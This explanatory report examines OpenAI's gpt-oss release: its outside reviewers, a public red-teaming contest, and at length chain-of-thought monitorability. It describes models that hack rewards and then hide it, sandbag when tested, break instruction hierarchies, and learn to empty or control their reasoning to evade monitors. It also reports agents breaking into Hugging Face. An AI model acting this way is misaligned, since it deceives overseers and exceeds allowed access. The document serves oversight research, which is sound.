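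OpenAI says it reviews assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. It doesn't identify which of the gpt-oss reviewers accepted. METR's post, which is critical about the thresholds, shows that an assessor can publish unwelcome findings under this arrangement. Readers can't know whether other assessors left anything out because they expected OpenAI to object.

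The reviewers' involvement also isn't an endorsement of the release. METR states that it didn't assess the model's overall capabilities or consider whether OpenAI should publish the weights. For the High criteria, OpenAI asked METR only whether the justifications were clear, not whether they were right. In the launch announcement, OpenAI accurately writes that outside experts reviewed its method, but a reader could easily think they had also approved the conclusion.

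### SecureBio as reviewer and tester

SecureBio, which had written the virology questions that OpenAI used in the card, reviewed OpenAI's method and ran its own biology tests on the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

The overlap has practical benefits. Few organisations can write credible tests of dangerous biology, and one that has already studied the training method is better able to notice a strange result. SecureBio is also the only reviewer that OpenAI says tested the fine-tuned model, so it could find problems that weren't visible in a draft.

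SecureBio advised on the method, contributed questions to OpenAI's own tests and produced separate results, so the evidence is less independent than a list of three reviewers and an outside tester would suggest. If SecureBio had a mistaken idea of which biology skills matter most, the same mistake could affect all three. Final testing by a different organisation would have been a better check. For SecureBio's manual red-teaming and longer design tasks, the card gives only OpenAI's own short summary, with no scores.

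### The public red-teaming challenge

After the release, anyone could examine the model. OpenAI ran its $500,000 contest on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that it covered gpt-oss-20b. Each entrant could report up to five problems, including deception and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating.

The contest partly made up for the lack of attention to the smaller model in OpenAI's severe-risk tests. But entrants looked for flaws in how the model behaves, while the worst-case tests measured how much harm an attacker could do after retraining it. An open contest is also poorly suited to testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, because the best entries would be dangerous to publish.

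More than 5,900 people took part in OpenAI's red-teaming challenge and submitted over 600 entries, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) from MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich. A team led by MCML member Shuo Chen reached the top 20 with a study of systematic weaknesses in safety training that relies on the model's reasoning, which is the kind OpenAI used for gpt-oss. The team's work also points towards safety training that depends less on a fixed chat template, the format that marks where each message begins and ends. Anyone who runs the model can alter that format.

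Holistic AI, which sells AI oversight software, was among the ten winners and received $50,000. It found weaknesses that appear when the model works as an agent. *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, an entry by ndurner, received an honourable mention for work on evaluation-aware sandbagging, in which a model does worse because it recognises that it is being tested. It also describes how the model's obedience to the instruction hierarchy breaks easily, which fits the poor hijacking scores in OpenAI's own tests.

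Sandbagging is the finding most relevant to the worst-case estimate, since a model that deliberately underperformed would look safer than it is. The honourable mention gives researchers a reason to check for sandbagging, but it doesn't show that sandbagging affected OpenAI's results. OpenAI tested a different, larger model, and its reinforcement learning rewarded good answers, which should discourage deliberate failure on similar tasks.

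These descriptions come from entrants or their employers, who have an interest in making the work sound important. Weedon (2025) points out in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that the contest also rewarded "novel" vulnerabilities. Rewarding novelty is a good way to find new kinds of failure, but it can't establish how often the model fails, because a well-known trick that works every day would not win a prize.

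### Peer review and replication

The research paper later passed peer review at ICLR 2026. Wallace and colleagues ended the original abstract by saying that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the conference version, they write that the results led them to believe the net new harm from the release "is limited". They don't explain the change, and it isn't clear whether the reviewers asked for it. The new wording replaces a statement about a company's decision, which outsiders can't check, with a claim about harm that other researchers can dispute.

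The paper's acceptance means that independent researchers considered the work worth publishing. It came too late to influence the release, and peer reviewers normally judge a paper from its text without rerunning the experiments. Rerunning these would have been especially difficult because OpenAI kept the fine-tuned weights private and only outlined the training.

No one appears to have published a replication of the fine-tuning experiments. In one respect, gpt-oss should be easier to check than a closed model, because anyone can start from the same weights. Several of the biology training sets are public, including WMDP and part of GPQA, and so are the hacking challenges. A research group could remove the refusals, train the model on this material and see whether the result is more capable than OpenAI's fine-tuned versions.

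Outside groups can't repeat OpenAI's work exactly, because the company used its own reinforcement learning software and in-house data and never published the tacit knowledge questions. Differences in scaffolding would also affect the scores. A lower score in a replication might only mean that the group was less skilled at training the model. A higher score would be much more informative, because it would show that OpenAI had underestimated the worst case.

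A new attempt could also use better tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) observes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. The protocol questions that counted heavily in 2025 partly did the same, because the model received no feedback on whether its advice had worked.

Replication is safer to attempt in cybersecurity, where a group can use public challenges on isolated machines. In biology, a successful attempt would produce the dangerous model that OpenAI was trying to rule out. The group would have to keep the weights secure and might have to withhold the details of its method, which would make its results about as hard for other researchers to verify as OpenAI's.

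## The unrestricted chain of thought

Anyone who runs gpt-oss can read the chain of thought it writes before it answers. OpenAI says it never trained the model to make this text look safe, because it wanted developers and researchers to be able to catch misbehavior by reading it. Users of OpenAI's closed models see only a summary of the reasoning.

### The three channels

gpt-oss writes its reasoning and its answer in one stream of tokens. The harmony format, which also ranks messages by their source, marks where each part begins and labels it with one of three channels. In its guide to the format, OpenAI reserves the analysis channel for the chain of thought and the final channel for text meant for the user. The commentary channel is mostly for calls to the developer's own tools. The software around the model reads these labels and decides what to display.

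Suppose a hotel uses gpt-oss as an assistant and tells it not to mention that the pool is closed unless a guest asks. A guest asks whether it will rain tomorrow. The table shows what the model might write.

| Channel | Text (invented example) | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|
| analysis | The guest wants tomorrow's weather, so I need the forecast tool. The hotel says not to bring up the closed pool. | the hotel's developers |
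| commentary | a request to the forecast tool for tomorrow's weather | the software that runs the tool |
| final | Yes, expect showers in the afternoon. | the guest |

The channels don't separate private and public text perfectly. Calls to the built-in browser and Python tools normally go in the analysis channel, and the model sometimes uses the commentary channel to tell the user what it is about to do. Software that shows only the final channel will hide those messages to the user too.

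After the model has answered, the software should delete the reasoning from the conversation before sending it back with the next question. The software should keep the reasoning only while the model is partway through a series of tool calls. A developer who wants to monitor the chain of thought therefore has to save it separately.

### What users of OpenAI's closed models see

OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that OpenAI's hosted models will not show the raw chain of thought "for the time being". In ChatGPT and the API, another model summarises the reasoning and blocks harmful content. OpenAI recommends that developers who use gpt-oss do the same, because the raw text may contain harmful material and may reveal things the developer wanted to keep private.

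Developers also have a commercial reason to keep raw reasoning secret. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) points out that other developers could use it to train their own models. OpenAI accepted this risk when it released the gpt-oss weights, since anyone who has them can generate as much of the model's reasoning as they like. The loss was presumably smaller than it would have been for OpenAI's best closed models, whose reasoning would have been more useful to a competitor.

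Hiding the chain of thought from users may help keep it faithful to the model's actual reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, worry that if users could see raw reasoning, developers would come under pressure to train it to look safe, partly to avoid legal trouble and bad publicity. They make no recommendation on whether to show it. With gpt-oss, this pressure could affect how OpenAI trains a successor, and it could also lead a company to retrain its own copy to avoid embarrassing reasoning.

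### Why OpenAI put no direct pressure on the reasoning

In the model card, OpenAI says it "decided not to put any direct optimization pressure on the CoT" of either model. Direct pressure means scoring the reasoning itself during training and adjusting the weights to raise the score. For example, a trainer could penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating.

OpenAI based this decision on experiments that Baker and colleagues published in March 2025. They found that reading a model's chain of thought helped detect misbehaviour. Models that exploit flaws in their training tasks often write openly about doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack". But when the researchers penalised models for "bad thoughts", the models could learn to hide their intentions and keep misbehaving.

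For example, suppose a model gets coding tasks that it can solve honestly only 30% of the time but can always pass by tampering with the tests. The trainers give it 1 point for passing and deduct half a point if they find an intention to cheat in its reasoning.

| What the model does | Average points for passing | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
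| Cheats without writing about it | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Reinforcement learning pushes the model towards whatever scores highest, which here is silent cheating. A larger penalty wouldn't help. If the trainers deducted 2 points, open cheating would score worse than honesty, but silent cheating would still score highest. The penalty works as intended only if the model can't cheat without writing about it. Otherwise, the trainers have to fix the tests.

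OpenAI also cites the paper by Korbak and colleagues, which has roughly 40 authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The paper gives two reasons why a chain of thought can reveal what a model is doing. The first is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to, which is useful, though a model could lose this tendency. The second is that models can't do hard enough tasks without writing out their reasoning.

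The second reason comes from the transformer architecture, which gpt-oss shares with nearly all other frontier models. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers, so a line of reasoning can pass through at most 36 before the model has to write a token. That token then enters at the bottom of the stack, and the model can continue from there. If a problem needs a long enough series of dependent steps, some intermediate results have to appear in the text.

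People can usually understand those results because the model first learned to write from human text. But the model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code, or write down harmless steps and leave out the incriminating ones. Korbak and colleagues therefore describe monitoring as an imperfect extra layer of safety. They also think it plausible that some training on the reasoning itself could make models safer, so they don't want developers to rule it out permanently.

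### Indirect pressure from training on the answers

OpenAI's promise covers only direct pressure. It did train the final answers of gpt-oss, for example by rewarding correct solutions and appropriate refusals, and Korbak and colleagues describe several ways such training can affect the reasoning:

- The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer. If training makes a model's answers sound agreeable, its reasoning may start to sound agreeable too.
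- People who rate answers may also see the reasoning and prefer answers that follow from pleasant reasoning. Training on their ratings passes that preference on to the model.
- Developers may read the reasoning to find cheating, fix the training tasks and train again. Over many rounds, this favours whatever cheating their monitors can't see.

Rewarding only correct results also has a risk, because the reasoning does not have to stay readable. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a review of how open-weight models are trained, mentions that GPT-5 sometimes produces gibberish in its chain of thought.

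The documents also don't explain how OpenAI's promise fits with deliberative alignment, which in its standard form directly shapes the chain of thought by training the model to imitate reasoning that applies a safety policy. OpenAI presumably means that it didn't score the reasoning during reinforcement learning, which is where the March 2025 experiments found the danger. But in its launch announcement, OpenAI made the broader claim that it "did not put any direct supervision on the CoT" of either model. It may have used a different form of deliberative alignment for gpt-oss.

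### What developers have to filter

Because OpenAI did not restrict the chain of thought, it can contain invented facts and language that violates OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI tells developers to filter, moderate or summarise it before showing it to users.

In a harmless example from the launch announcement, the developer forbids gpt-oss-120b to say "5" in any form, and a user asks it to count to five. The model repeatedly mentions the number in its reasoning, then counts to four in its answer and finishes with "about 4.9". OpenAI says the model reliably follows system instructions in its output but often disobeys them in its chain of thought. If the forbidden text were a customer's address or a password, the model could leak it in the same way to anyone who can read the reasoning.

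A developer who follows OpenAI's advice has to build or buy a summariser and check that harmful content doesn't get through it. Hiding the reasoning takes less work, but then users can't check how the model reached its answer. The warning matters less to someone running gpt-oss alone at home, who is both the developer and the user. Visible reasoning can also help attackers see why an attempt failed and change their approach.

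Chain-of-thought monitoring is most useful to a company that runs gpt-oss for other people, which can look for signs that the model is deceiving a customer or that a customer is misusing the model. Monitoring doesn't protect against someone who runs the weights privately. A company can also lose the benefit by accident if it fine-tunes its copy to produce polite, policy-compliant reasoning, because this puts the kind of pressure on the chain of thought that OpenAI avoided.

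### What the card doesn't measure

OpenAI covers all this in three short paragraphs of the card, under the heading "Hallucinated chains of thought". They give no measurements, so developers can't learn from the card how often the reasoning breaks a safety policy or contains invented facts, or how much misbehaviour a monitor would catch.

Measuring the last of these would have been hard in August 2025, because OpenAI had not yet published a standard set of tests. It published one in December, in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). But it could easily have measured policy violations by running the automatic grader that already checked the models' answers for disallowed content on their reasoning too.

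OpenAI later added monitorability results to the cards for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The list of updated cards on its alignment blog doesn't include gpt-oss. OpenAI also published datasets and code from these tests, so outsiders can run at least part of the suite on gpt-oss themselves.

This kind of test can't confirm that OpenAI put no direct pressure on the reasoning, because the weights don't record how the trainer scored each attempt. An outsider would need to see the reward code and training logs. The counting example fits OpenAI's account, since a model trained to obey rules in its reasoning would probably have avoided the number there too. But OpenAI chose the example, and a model that uses the number in its reasoning could still have learned to hide something else.

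gpt-oss does much better on other kinds of openness. Davies and Bearman propose five things that developers should disclose about monitorability, beginning with access to the raw chain of thought and details of the model's architecture for qualified outsiders. With gpt-oss, everyone has both. Researchers can then measure the other four for themselves:

- how easily people can read the reasoning
- whether it reflects how the model actually reached its answer
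- how much harmful behaviour gets past a monitor
- how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone

### What researchers have found in gpt-oss's reasoning

Studies of gpt-oss have asked whether its reasoning is faithful, meaning that it includes what influenced the answer, and whether it is monitorable, meaning that a reader can use it to detect a particular behaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, argues that monitorability matters more in practice. A chain of thought can reveal that the model cheated even if it leaves out much of what happened inside the model.

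Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested faithfulness in gpt-oss-120b and 11 other open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and science, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint pointing to a particular answer. The hints included the opinion of a supposed authority, information hidden in the question's metadata and an answer obtained unethically. In 10,276 of the 41,832 runs, a hint changed the model's answer, and Young checked whether the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning.

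The models' overall faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. They were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or cited an authority's opinion (53.9%). Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did.

Young also searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words that referred to the hint. Across all the models, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained such words, compared with 28.6% of the answers. A comment posted with *Lie to Me* on a paper-sharing site puts the figures for gpt-oss-120b at 93% for the reasoning and 0% for the answers.

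If those figures are right, the hint is nearly always mentioned in gpt-oss-120b's reasoning but never in its answers, which strongly supports monitoring the reasoning. Young interprets the gap as a sign that models suppress what they know. For gpt-oss, the gap may simply arise because a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves little room to explain what influenced it.

The 93% may also be too high. A keyword search can count a model that mentions a hint only to dismiss it, even if the hint then changes its answer. Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that cited an authority's opinion, some of the methods agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

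A model can also answer questions like these without writing out its reasoning, so the results mostly reflect what it habitually writes down. The results don't show how much gpt-oss would reveal during prolonged sabotage, which might require it to plan in text.

*BiasTrace* (2026) is closer to a test of monitorability. It used another model to predict from the reasoning whether an answer would be socially biased, based on a list of warning signs found in the reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen3. The method also beat simpler baselines on gpt-oss-120b, but it was less accurate than on Qwen3. The most useful warning sign in Qwen3 was overthinking, which gpt-oss-120b didn't show.

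Part of the difficulty is that gpt-oss-120b wrote so little. Its reasoning averaged 86 tokens at medium effort and 24 at low effort. At low effort the median was zero, so at least half of the answers came with no reasoning. By contrast, gpt-oss-20b averaged more than 20,000 tokens per problem on competition mathematics at high effort. A developer who chooses low effort to save money may leave a monitor with no reasoning to check, and OpenAI doesn't mention this in its advice on monitoring.

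Because the weights are open, researchers can also study whether the reasoning contributes to the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) examines epiphenomenal reasoning, which the model writes but does not need in order to reach the answer. For gpt-oss-20b, the researchers collected 16 chains of thought for each question and used software that reads the model's internal activity. With a closed model, outsiders would have neither the raw chains of thought nor access to the internals.

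### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of leaving the reasoning alone

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, thirteen months after gpt-oss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

In the main tests, Astra carried out a task, and a second model, the monitor, tried to determine something about what Astra had done, such as whether it had cheated. OpenAI gave the monitor Astra's reasoning, its actions or both. The monitor's score depends on how much misbehaviour it catches and how often it correctly clears innocent behaviour. For most reasoning lengths, a monitor given only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors given only the actions did better on Astra than on Sol.

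Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. It produced shorter chains of thought, left them empty more often, and tended to omit the evidence that a monitor needs. When its reasoning was longer, the gap mostly disappeared, but not in every test. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning looked independent of that opinion.

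Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about their chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. When the chain of thought was about 1,000 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In one example, OpenAI told Astra not to think about a history question. Astra filled its reasoning with a description of sunlight on a desk and still answered correctly.

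Six months earlier, OpenAI had found that reasoning models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and called the result good news for monitoring. Those tests included two families of open-weight models, and letting a model think for longer made its control worse. The results for Astra show that reassuring evidence about one generation of models can quickly stop applying to the next.

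OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. In a sabotage test, a sensitive monitor that could read both Astra's reasoning and its actions caught nearly every attempt. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitor. OpenAI released Astra because it judged the model more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions.

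The likely cause of Astra's decline in monitorability matters most for gpt-oss. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning. If so, monitorability fell even though OpenAI had followed the policy meant to protect it. The March 2025 experiments still give developers good reason to avoid direct pressure, but avoiding it evidently isn't enough to preserve monitorability.

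OpenAI is still investigating, but it found that during reinforcement learning Astra gained more control over its reasoning and became better at doing tasks without any reasoning text. AISI estimates that the length of task Astra can manage without reasoning text may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the stronger of Korbak and colleagues' two reasons for optimism, because a model with this ability needs to write down less of its reasoning.

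Another possible cause is architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through some of the same layers more than once. That would let it do more steps before writing a token. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed the report. OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes to the architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried more about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Anyone can inspect gpt-oss directly and see that it has 36 ordinary layers.

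Opinions differ on how long CoT monitoring will remain useful. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, an outside commentary, puts the chances "very high" that monitoring will no longer serve its current purpose within a year. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is more hopeful but concludes that developers also need ways to check a model's alignment without reading its reasoning. OpenAI says it won't accept further declines beyond a certain limit, which it hasn't specified, unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned.

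There is still a strong case for reading a model's reasoning while that is possible. Davies and Bearman report that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught them if it had been running.

The news about Astra changes little for gpt-oss itself. The weights haven't changed since August 2025, so an unmodified copy is as easy to monitor now as it was then. gpt-oss is also a weaker model that probably still has to write out its reasoning on hard problems. That makes it convenient for research but a less reliable guide to newer models, because a monitor that works well on gpt-oss could fail on a model that needs to write much less.
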